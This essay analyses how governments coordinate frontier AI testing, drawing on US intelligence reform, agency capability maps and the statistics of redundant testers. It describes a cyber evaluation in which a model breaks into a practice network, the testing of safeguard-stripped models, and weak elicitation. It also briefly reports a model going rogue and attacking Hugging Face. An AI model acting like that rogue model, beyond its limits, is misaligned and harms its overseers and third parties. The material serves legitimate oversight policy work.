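# Coordinating government testing of frontier AI, with lessons from US intelligence reform after 2001

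## Why governments test frontier AI, and what intelligence reform tried to fix

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments test these models because an ability that helps a programmer fix software or a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone hack a power company or grow a pathogen, and because the companies that build the models have a stake in the results. The testers now include AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI but usually can't regulate it, as well as regulators, cyber and intelligence agencies, energy laboratories and military evaluators. They often want the same models and the same few specialists, and they report to different ministers.

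The United States has already tried, on a very large scale, to make a group of expert agencies work together. Its intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded by putting a new director over all of them. That reform is now more than twenty years old, so there is a long record against which to check advice about coordinating AI testing.

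### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the developer releases the model.

In a simple cyber evaluation, testers build a small network with no outside connection, leave a known weakness in one of its servers and hide a string of characters on a machine further in. They give the model a command line and some ordinary hacking tools, and instruct it to find the string. The model must locate the weak server, break in, collect passwords and use them to reach the next machine. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right string or doesn't. The testers repeat the exercise because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

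A test result depends on more than the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$) and may report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes fifty attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). Clearer instructions, better tools and more computing time can also raise the score. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A success shows that the model can do the task, unless it had seen the answer in training, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to do the task with the tools they had.

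Access matters for a similar reason. The public version of a model may refuse to attack the practice network, which doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around the refusal. Testers who want to measure ability therefore need a version without the safeguards, and if a model runs only on its developer's computers, only the developer can supply one. In the United States, developers give such versions to CAISSI, the AI institute in the Commerce Department (called AISI until June 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026). In a May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute's parent agency, NIST, said that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards and that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That count doesn't show how thorough each test was or whether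 any developer changed a product as a result.

Interpreting a test score also takes expertise. A good network specialist can tell whether the practice network resembles a real one. The gap between scoring a test and interpreting the result is wider in biology. A tester can mark a model's answers about laboratory procedure at a desk, but only someone with years of laboratory experience can judge whether those answers would get a novice past the steps where novices usually fail.

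### What different testers want from the same test

Say that a model finds the hidden string in 3 attempts out of 20.

Staff at an AI institute want a measurement, so they will ask how precise the figure is and how it compares with the figures for last year's model or a competitor's. It is not very precise, since three successes in twenty fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. To compare models, the staff need to hold the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts constant, even where a different set-up would raise one model's score.

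A regulator wants grounds for action, so the 15% matters only in relation to some rule, such as a level of risk above which a developer must add protections or delay a release. A regulator will often care more about the model customers receive, with its safeguards, than about a version with the safeguards removed. It also needs evidence that can withstand a legal challenge from the developer, which requires records of who ran which tests, and when.

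A defence evaluator is a military or intelligence body that tests AI models, either to warn of threats or to decide whether to procure them for its own use. For threat warning, its staff want to know what a hostile service could do with the model, so they will want to test it with the safeguards off, skilled operators and a target that looks like a real government system. For procurement, they want to know whether their own people can rely on it. The same result can therefore matter for one purpose and not the other, since a 15% success rate is alarming if an attacker can keep trying but makes a tool close to useless if it has to work the first time.

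Two bodies can competently test the same model for different purposes and report opposite findings, and a coordinator who treats every such difference as an error to correct will do damage. A single office can also test for several purposes. NIST says the aims of CAISI's agreements include voluntary product improvements, a clear understanding in government of what AI can do, and knowledge of the state of international competition. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

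### Two failures, two diagnoses

Responsibility for American intelligence before 2001 was similarly divided. The 9/11 Commission counted 15 agencies or parts of agencies in the "intelligence community" in *How to Do It?*, the chapter on organisation in its July 2004 report. Gordon Lederman, in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, describes two lines of division. The first separated the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which ran spies, analysed material from every source and stood outside any department, from the Department of Defense agencies that intercepted communications and took satellite pictures. The second separated foreign intelligence from domestic intelligence, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handled. The State, Treasury and Energy departments had smaller intelligence offices. The Director of Central Intelligence nominally led the whole community while also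 running the CIA and advising the president, but had little say over most of the money. Lederman thinks this arrangement was arguably good enough for the Cold War, when the Soviet target moved slowly and each agency could work separately on its own specialty.

The 9/11 Commission investigated how the government had missed al-Qaeda's plot. It found that different agencies had held pieces of the story and that "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case". It traced much of this to incentives, since officials risked punishment for disclosing too much but not for sharing nothing. The commission also objected to duplicated work. By 2004 four separate units were analysing terrorism, at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and a new joint centre, and the FBI was building up its own capacity. There were not enough experienced analysts to staff them all.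 To pool people and information, the commission recommended creating a national counterterrorism centre, which would absorb much of the existing analytical talent, and appointing a single director above the agencies.

The Iraq failure was different. In October 2002 the agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons and held between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Some offices dissented on particular points, but this did not change the overall judgement. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found that nearly all of it was untrue. The WMD Commission, the second of the two inquiries, judged the agencies "dead wrong" in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) and blamed poor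 collection and analysts who were too attached to their assumptions. The Senate's intelligence committee had already concluded, as CNN (2004) reported, that a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes led the agencies to read ambiguous evidence as conclusive.

The WMD Commission explains how the presumption grew. After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts discovered they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and were determined not to do so again. Saddam Hussein's evasions with weapons inspectors then hardened their suspicion. Over the following decade, a reasonable working hypothesis became a belief that no evidence could dislodge, because analysts accepted reports that fitted it and explained away those that did not. The president's daily briefings made this worse by repeating material from a handful of sources so often that it seemed widely corroborated.

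The agencies therefore made opposite errors, missing a real threat in 2001 and believing in a nonexistent one in 2002. *Intelligence Failures*, by the economists Garicano and Posner (2005), treated both as problems of organisation, as Washington did. But the two errors call for conflicting remedies. Bringing agencies together helps if they are failing to pool what they know, but may make matters worse if they agree too readily. The commissions disagreed on this point. The 9/11 Commission wanted analysts moved into a large centre. Eight months later the WMD Commission recommended keeping analysts dispersed "as opposed to consolidation in large 'centers'", and complained that the pull of the new counterterrorism centre was separating experts on regions from experts on technology.

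The WMD Commission also wanted a much more integrated system, above all for collecting intelligence, and part of the Iraq failure was that officials did not pass on what they knew. The case that Iraq had biological weapons rested heavily on a source known as "Curveball", and CIA officials did not tell policymakers about serious new doubts over the source's reliability before the secretary of state spoke to the United Nations in February 2003. More sharing would have helped, but the Iraq case shows the danger of pooling judgement, and with it the habit of counting one piece of evidence several times. The same distinction applies to AI testing. Two agencies can usefully exchange the full record of a test, including their doubts about it, but if both then draw their conclusions from that one record, they have produced only one finding. The usual term for this problem is correlated error, the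 tendency of two evaluators to make the same mistake because they share methods, data or incentives.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act (IRTPA) in December 2004, about halfway through the WMD Commission's inquiry. The act set up the counterterrorism centre and the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI). In the WMD Commission's view, it gave the DNI broad responsibilities but ambiguous powers.

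*The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow, 2012) suggests that IRTPA was shaped by the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons as well as the one in 2001. Philip Zelikow had been executive director of the 9/11 Commission, which never discussed the Iraqi weapons estimate. But some of its members and staff wanted a director who would stand apart from any one agency's views, and Zelikow sees some influence of Iraq in that. The commission had proposed placing the director in the White House, which Democrats who believed that the White House had politicised the Iraq intelligence refused to accept. The idea of such a director was also much older than either failure, and Zelikow quotes the historian Ernest May's remark that Washington "teems with solutions in search of problems". James Schlesinger, a White House budget official, had suggested the idea in 1971.

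Congress took an old proposal, bargained over it for a few months and applied it to two problems that it only partly fitted, so the reform's later success or failure is weak evidence for or against either diagnosis. Zelikow and Lederman also argue for the reform as insiders, since both worked for the commission whose proposal became the law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Testers can repeat an experiment on an AI model, but intelligence agencies usually have no comparable way to check their conclusions about an adversary's secrets. After ten years of effort, the agencies still had no good intelligence on Iraq's weapons, according to the WMD Commission, and only an invasion settled the question. A tester who doubts a result from the practice network can rerun the test the same afternoon, provided the developer has not withdrawn the model. This weakens the case for keeping several permanent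 teams to debate fragmentary evidence, because for many questions about a model, another experiment is more useful than another opinion.

Repeating tests does little to keep agencies from agreeing too readily, because repetition only reduces the effect of bad luck. Fifty more runs will probably turn up the rare success that ten runs missed. But if the tools are poor, more runs will reproduce the same false reassurance, and a second agency that borrows those tools will confirm it. Some questions also can't be answered by any number of runs. The WMD Commission doubted that weapons experts who combed reports for technical details would ever have asked whether Saddam was bluffing. Similarly, a cyber score doesn't show who would use the model for an attack, or whether they would need it.

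AI institutes also differ from intelligence agencies in that they mostly have to ask for access to what they study. CAISI gets its models through agreements with the companies that make them. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the current administration's directives. One of the 9/11 Commission's central arguments was that agencies should stop behaving as if they owned their information, because taxpayers had paid to collect it. That argument is weaker for AI testing, because taxpayers did not pay for a company's unreleased model, and a company that sees every candid test result go straight to a regulator may hand over less next time. Sharing by default would therefore take a good deal of negotiation about who may see what.

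But dependence on firms also adds to the case for putting someone in charge, at least of requests to developers. If five agencies separately ask one developer for the same stripped-down model, they will use up its engineers' time and its willingness to help. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in the US government for such work. The WMD Commission's complaint that the Iraq estimate did not convey how thin its evidence was also still applies when testers depend on firms. Evaluators who had only two weeks with a restricted version of a model should state this next to their conclusion.

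The last difference is size. By Zelikow's figure, the main US intelligence budget was $55 billion in 2012, which would have ranked fourth among cabinet departments by discretionary spending. No AI institute has anything close to that. Even with that much money available, the 9/11 Commission thought there were too few experts to staff four or five terrorism units. The objection is stronger for AI testing that needs people who can both draw out a frontier model's capabilities and judge a virology protocol. The WMD Commission's proposals for encouraging independent thinking included competing analysis across the agencies, a new unit for long-term work and a research institute outside government. AI testers don't have the resources for most of that. They can perhaps manage a second check, made by different people with different methods, on the few results that would change a decision.

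Coordination also places a greater burden on a small workforce. The WMD Commission worried that too large a staff around the DNI would slow down officers in the field. In AI testing, a coordinating office would probably have to draw its staff from the people who now run the tests.

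## Mapping who can test what

Before anyone moves testers into a coordinating office, somebody has to find out where they are and what they can do. A table is enough, with hazards as the rows and public bodies as the columns. Five hazards cover most of what governments worry about: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, loss of control and ordinary consumer harm. Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't readily stop it. Consumer harm includes bad medical advice and fraud. The 9/11 Commission did a small version of this mapping for the government's terrorism units.

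### Five questions for each cell

A tick in a cell is nearly worthless, because almost any agency can claim an interest in cyber security. For each pairing of a hazard and a body, a coordinator should ask five things:

- Which models can the body get, and can it get them without their safeguards?
- Who are its specialists, and do they hold security clearances? A tester without one may not be able to find out whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.
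- Does it have computers approved for secret material, and secure enough that a developer would trust them with an unreleased model?
- What can it compel by law? It might be able to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company, or it might have to ask nicely.
- Who receives the result, and can that person act on it?

The best evidence for any of these answers is the last test the body completed. A coordinator can ask which model was tested, when the body received it, who ran the test, on what machines, and who read the report. If the body can't name a completed test, its cell should not count as working capacity, regardless of what is written in its founding document.

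Most of the work of testing needs people, so a count of machines leaves it out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that testers have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. People are also harder to move or replace than anything else in the table.

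"Cyber" is also too broad to be a single heading. In May 2026, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said in response to CAISI's new testing agreements that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A threat model describes who might attack, what they would attack and how. One office may test whether a model helps a beginner break into a small business while another tests whether it helps a foreign intelligence service get into a power grid. Both tests would appear in the same cell, even though neither can substitute for the other.

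### CAISSI's history and budget

CAISSI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it towards national security risks and foreign AI, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

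Leadership of the US center for AI safety has been unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November, the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

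CAISSI has agreements with five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In late June, Meta was the only major American developer still resisting federal review, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). An inventory should mark Meta's position since then as unknown until someone confirms it. CAISSI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, so it could examine those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISSI found DeepSeek's model weak on accuracy, security and cost.

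The count of more than 40 completed evaluations dates from May 2026. CAISI has since stopped publishing its findings, reportedly because it was instructed to, so outsiders can't easily update the count. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to reconsider that instruction.

CAISI does this work on a very small budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is less than a fifth of the $55 million that *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives for all of NIST's AI research. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year by including a loan from a federal technology fund. In November, ABC News still gave the allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would be roughly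 $80 million.

The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISI. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that it would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The larger figure is close to what Britain spends, partly because IFP compared its staffing estimates with UK AISI's. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it matched Britain as a share of government spending, but this is a poor guide to need because a test costs about the same whichever country pays for it.

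### The American bodies

In the table below, "tests" means the body is known to have tested frontier models for that hazard. "Role" means an official document gives the body a part in the work, but no completed test is known.

| Hazard | CAISSI | Energy Department and its nuclear security arm | NSA's AI Security Center | CISA | Pentagon AI and test offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tests | Role | Role | Role | Role |
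| Biological and chemical | Tests | Role | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nuclear | Role | Tests | None known | None known | Unknown |
| Loss of control | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Consumer harm | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The Energy Department's strength is its national laboratories, ten of which joined the TRAINS Taskforce at its start, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's warheads and has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. Few others could do this, because the law bars nearly everyone outside the nuclear programme from seeing facts about weapon design. CAISI can arrange a nuclear test but would need Energy's staff to judge the answers.

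The role of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, is harder to determine. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention the agency's AI Security Center. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the president asked the center in a separate memorandum to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. It is unknown whether the center's staff also run the cyber benchmark.

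CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends civilian government networks and helps operators of power, water and other essential systems. It can give orders to civilian agencies about their networks but not to AI developers.

The Pentagon has two relevant offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office brings AI into military use and belongs to the taskforce. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether military equipment works under realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the second office to 46 posts, about half its previous size, but its legal duties stayed the same.

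### Britain and the European Union

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the science and technology ministry and has no power to regulate. Developers give it models voluntarily. Its teams work on cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control and the strength of safeguards, and it runs a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has the country's main expertise in chemical and biological defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Sector regulators, such as Ofcom for online services and the medicines regulator for medical devices, hold the legal power. They regulate products and services in their own fields, and none is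 responsible for frontier models in general.

The European Union's testing powers come from legislation, the AI Act. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission that began work in 2024, oversees general-purpose models under the act, while national authorities supervise most AI products. The office can demand documents and require access to a model to test it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

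The AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security, which remain the responsibility of member states. The EU therefore has no defence evaluator of its own.

| Hazard | UK AISI | NCSC | UK defence laboratories | UK sector regulators | EU AI Office | EU scientific panel | EU national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tests | Role | Unknown | Unknown | Role | Advises | Unknown |
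| Biological and chemical | Tests | None known | Role | None known | Role | Advises | None known |
| Nuclear | Unknown | None known | Unknown | None known | Role | Advises | None known |
| Loss of control | Tests | None known | None known | None known | Role | Advises | None known |
| Consumer harm | Some research | None known | None known | Role | Unknown | Unknown | Role |

A complete map would give five answers for each of these cells, but one row per body is a reasonable first draft because access, legal power and the recipient of the result depend mostly on the body. The staffing answers need more care, since an agency with dozens of cleared network specialists may have no virologist.

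| Body | Model access | Cleared staff for AI testing | Secure computing | Legal power over developers | Who receives results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Agreements with five developers | Number unknown | Agreements allow classified testing; own machines unknown | None | Developers and other agencies |
| Energy Department | Anthropic's models; others unknown | Some; number unknown | Yes | None known | Unknown |
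| NSA | Up to 30 days, if the developer volunteers | Number unknown | Yes | Decides which models count as covered; can't license them | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| CISA | Patchy in spring 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Pentagon offices | Unknown | Number unknown | Yes | Can set terms as a buyer | Military users and buyers |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Number unknown | Unknown | None | Developers, ministers and, in part, the public |
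| NCSC | Unknown | Number unknown | Yes | None | Government; public guidance |
| UK defence laboratories | Unknown | Number unknown | Yes | None | Defence ministry |
| UK sector regulators | Can demand information in their own field | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, over products and services | The regulator's own case staff |
| EU AI Office | Can require it by law | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | The Commission and the developer |
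| EU scientific panel | Through the AI Office | Unknown | None known | None; can issue alerts | AI Office |
| EU national authorities | Through product supervision | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, over products | National enforcement staff |

### Gaps, crowds and thin cells

Loss of control is the most worrying row in the American table. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to FedScoop, Obernolte told a House hearing that this showed how urgent CAISSI's mission was. Yet NIST (2026) did not name loss of control among the five focus areas it listed for the institute in March, which were spreading the use of AI, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment might cover a model that escapes its makers'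 control. Somebody should ask CAISSI whether it does, and who there works on it.

The consumer row is empty because none of the five American bodies is a consumer regulator. A column for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, would probably fill part of it. Anyone compiling an inventory like this should check for missing columns before reporting a blank row as a gap. Even so, no American body does for chatbots what the road safety agency does for cars. According to ABC News, that agency crashes the cars, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets the standards.

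The cyber row is the most crowded, with an entry in all five American columns. The executive order also gives roles to the Treasury and the National Cyber Director, a White House post. Only CAISI is known to have tested a range of frontier models, so most of these bodies may use test results rather than produce them. Before cutting anything as duplication, a coordinator should find out how many of them have ever run a test.

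Other cells have few staff, and a rough calculation suggests how few. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people if CAISSI bought no computing time, and $15 million would pay for 42. In IFP's budget for a fully equipped institute, about a quarter of the money for specialist work goes to monitoring AI progress and running tests, and nearly half goes to building tests. If CAISSI divided 28 people in the same proportions, seven would monitor progress and run tests, which leaves one or two each for cyber, biology, chemistry and the Chinese models. Staff on loan from other agencies and guest researchers, whom CAISSI invites in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, would raise the number, while spending on computing would lower it.

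In a cell like that, one resignation can end the work. Reuters reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, and at this scale three people might be the only ones who understand a particular test. Some turnover is also deliberate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that government struggles to compete with private salaries and wants talented people to serve "tours of duty". The inventory should therefore record when each specialist's tour ends and who could run the next test if that person left tomorrow.

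### Mandates and working capacity

The easiest way to fill in such a table is from laws, orders and agency websites, but the result can be misleading because these sources describe what each body is supposed to do. CISA, for example, is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, so the table would show it as able to test for cyber risks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made large automated cyber attacks much more feasible. Weeks after Mythos came out, according to IFP, CISA still did not have access to it, so it could not test the model despite its mandate.

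An agency given a new task doesn't necessarily get new money for it. The executive order told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for software weaknesses found with AI, but the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for it. The service also found it unclear what resources and roles agencies would have for technical work such as the cyber benchmark. Some of this may since have been settled in private. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. An official with the right clearance could probably replace several of the "role" and "unknown" entries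 above quickly.

Formal documents can also understate power. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, which suggests entering "none" under legal power. But the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider that episode as well as the order's wording.

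The EU AI Office would rank first in the table if legal power were the only criterion. Its right to demand a model is much more valuable if it already has staff who can draw out the model's abilities than if it has to hire them first. Its cells should therefore give the date of its first completed test for each hazard, which is currently unknown.

Shared resources create a different error, because two bodies can each list them and they get counted twice. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but that doesn't mean CAISI owns suitable machines. If it borrows them from an Energy Department laboratory and both list them, the table will show two secure facilities instead of one. Specialists can be counted twice too. By May 2026 the TRAINS Taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. If CAISI lists a virologist on the taskforce and the virologist's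 own agency does too, a planner will think the government has two. Listing specialists by name, with their home agency and the share of the week they can give to testing, removes the double count.

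## Deciding which overlaps to keep

A budget official who sees five American bodies in the cyber row of the map will probably want to cut some of them. The cuts may or may not be worthwhile, depending on whether the overlap is duplication or redundancy, which look the same on an organisation chart. Duplication is overlap that repeats work without lowering the chance of error enough to justify its cost. Redundancy is overlap kept on purpose, because a second check that works differently catches errors that the first one misses.

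### The case for a second check

The classic defence of overlap in government is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau argued against reformers who wanted to give each task to exactly one agency. That arrangement looks efficient, but it leaves no backup if the agency fails.

Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems* (1985), in a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes, uses a car to show how several unreliable parts can make up a very reliable whole. The car has two brake circuits, and either can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third such circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

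A spare can also reveal an error that nobody suspected. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post that applies Landau's ideas to military purchasing, uses the example of rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying more than $400 million per launch on average, and it learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only because SpaceX built a competing rocket, though the comparison is rough because launches differ. Weak elicitation is similarly hard to notice, because a low score alone doesn't show that it is too low. If a second team gets the same model to do the task, the first team's mistake becomes obvious.

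Overlap protects against failure only if the parts fail separately. Four engines protect a plane well against a fault in one of them, but a British Airways 747 lost all four in 1982 after flying into a cloud of volcanic ash near Java.

### How much a second tester adds

Suppose that each of two evaluators misses a dangerous ability with probability $p = 0.2$. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher:

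$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same things. The formula comes from scoring a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The chance that both miss is then the average of the product of the two scores. That equals the product of their averages, $p^2$, plus their covariance, which is $r$ times the variance $p(1-p)$.

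With $r = 0.5$ the result is $0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12$, and with $r = 1$ it is 0.20, the same as for one tester. Out of 100 dangerous abilities, the first tester misses 20. An independent second tester finds 16 of those, one with $r = 0.5$ finds 8, and one with $r = 1$ finds none but costs just as much.

A weaker second tester can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If the first team misses 20% of dangerous abilities and a weaker team misses 40%, but their errors are unrelated, both miss the same ability with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. With a second team as good as the first but with errors correlated at $r = 0.5$, that probability is 0.12. The independent team could miss 60% and still do as well. A coordinator should therefore ask how a candidate's methods differ from the first team's before asking how good the candidate is.

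Two testing teams have to differ in the things that cause them to miss problems. Teams with separate names and budgets will still tend to miss the same problems if they use the same attack tools, share test sets or learned the work from the same people. Giving both teams a version of the model that still refuses some requests has the same effect.

Some abilities are hard for anyone to draw out, so complete independence is unlikely, and a coordinator won't know $r$ for a real pair of testers without measuring it. The coordinator can estimate it by giving both teams models whose abilities someone else has already established and counting how often both teams miss one. This takes many trials. In 20 trials, independent teams would both miss about once and teams with $r = 0.5$ two or three times, a difference that luck could easily produce. In 100 trials, the expected counts are 4 and 12, a large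 enough difference to be useful.

Spending the money on the first team's tools would be better than adding a second team with $r = 0.5$ if it cut the first team's miss rate from 20% to below 12%.

### The price in false alarms

A second tester can also add false alarms. If each tester raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models and a government acts on an alarm from either one, two independent testers will raise false alarms on $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of harmless models. It could instead act only when both testers raise an alarm. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that the testers' misses are as correlated as their false alarms.

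| Arrangement | Misses a dangerous ability | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 5% |
| Two independent testers, either alarm counts | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two testers with r = 0.5, either alarm counts | 12% | 7.4% |
| Two independent testers, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Two testers with r = 0.5, both must agree | 28% | 2.6% |

If independent testers must all agree before reporting a dangerous ability, they miss almost twice as many as one tester alone. An interagency committee that issues only findings every member accepts is in effect using this rule.

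Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common the dangerous ability is. If 10 models in 100 have it, adding an independent tester prevents 1.6 misses and causes about 4.3 more false alarms, or roughly 2.7 for each miss prevented. If only one model in 100 has it, the ratio rises to about 29 false alarms for each miss prevented. That may still be acceptable when testing whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be far too many when testing for bad tax advice.

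False alarms in AI testing are often easy to resolve. If a team says a model broke into a practice network, it can hand over the log, and someone else can replay the attack. Alarms that rest on judgement are harder to resolve, as when one biologist thinks a model's advice would get a novice past a difficult laboratory step and another disagrees. In either case, it is sensible to check a first alarm before restricting anything.

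### When a second tester makes things worse

The calculation so far assumes that a tester works as hard with a colleague as without one. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, instead modelled agencies that choose how hard to work. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, explains that research takes effort and resources, and an agency gains less from doing it if another agency's research will probably be good enough.

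A little slackening can cancel the benefit of a second team. With $r = 0.5$, if each team's miss rate rises from 20% to 31% because it is counting on the other, the pair is no better than the single tester it replaced. If the teams were independent, each one's miss rate could rise to about 45% before that happened.

In Ting's model, redundancy can help political leaders when agencies don't share their aims, but it helps less if even one agency's aims are close to theirs. It can also be unnecessary if leaders can take the job away from an agency that does it badly, though this is hard to do in government. According to a National Academies study of intelligence analysis, intelligence agencies rarely fear going out of business, which limits how much they benefit from competition.

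These results come from models, so the size of the effect in a real testing office is unknown, and competition may even increase effort. Stephenson acknowledges that agencies that want to look well informed may work harder when they have a rival, and two AI testing teams might well race to find the first serious flaw. Companies have tried to exploit this. Kamarck (2005), in *Transforming the Intelligence Community*, describes how Canon splits product teams into groups that develop competing approaches and then argue about them. But Kamarck also cites the organisational theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, who found that internal competitions harmed everyone, including the winners, who had a stake in the organisation.

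Rivalry discourages intelligence agencies from sharing information. Sales (2010) argues in *Share and Share Alike* that these agencies try to maximise their influence over senior policymakers and their freedom from interference. An agency that shares information may see a rival get the credit for the results, so it keeps the information to itself. A second AI tester might likewise work hard to get a model to do a task, then refuse to tell the first tester how it succeeded.

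One way to reduce slackening is to give the testers different halves of a problem. In Stephenson's numerical example, two pieces of information are worth 10 together, but either one alone is worth only 3, and each costs 6 to obtain. A single agency would have to spend 12 to get 10, or 6 to get 3, so it does nothing. With two agencies, each can raise the value from 3 to 10 by spending 6, provided it expects the other to do its part. If either doubts that, both stay idle, so somebody has to convince each agency that the other will follow through.

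Some problems in AI testing need findings from more than one body. One body can measure whether a model finds weaknesses in the software that controls power stations, while another finds out how many power stations have that software exposed to the internet. A coordinator who saw both bodies listed under cybersecurity and cut one as a duplicate would make the other's work nearly worthless.

Extra safeguards can also create new dangers. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that the rush to put more guards on American nuclear sites after the 2001 attacks could make those sites less secure in three ways. A single fault could defeat several safeguards at once (a common-mode error), for example if a new guard were secretly working for the terrorists. Guards could leave the job to one another (social shirking). People could also take more risks because they felt protected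 (overcompensation).

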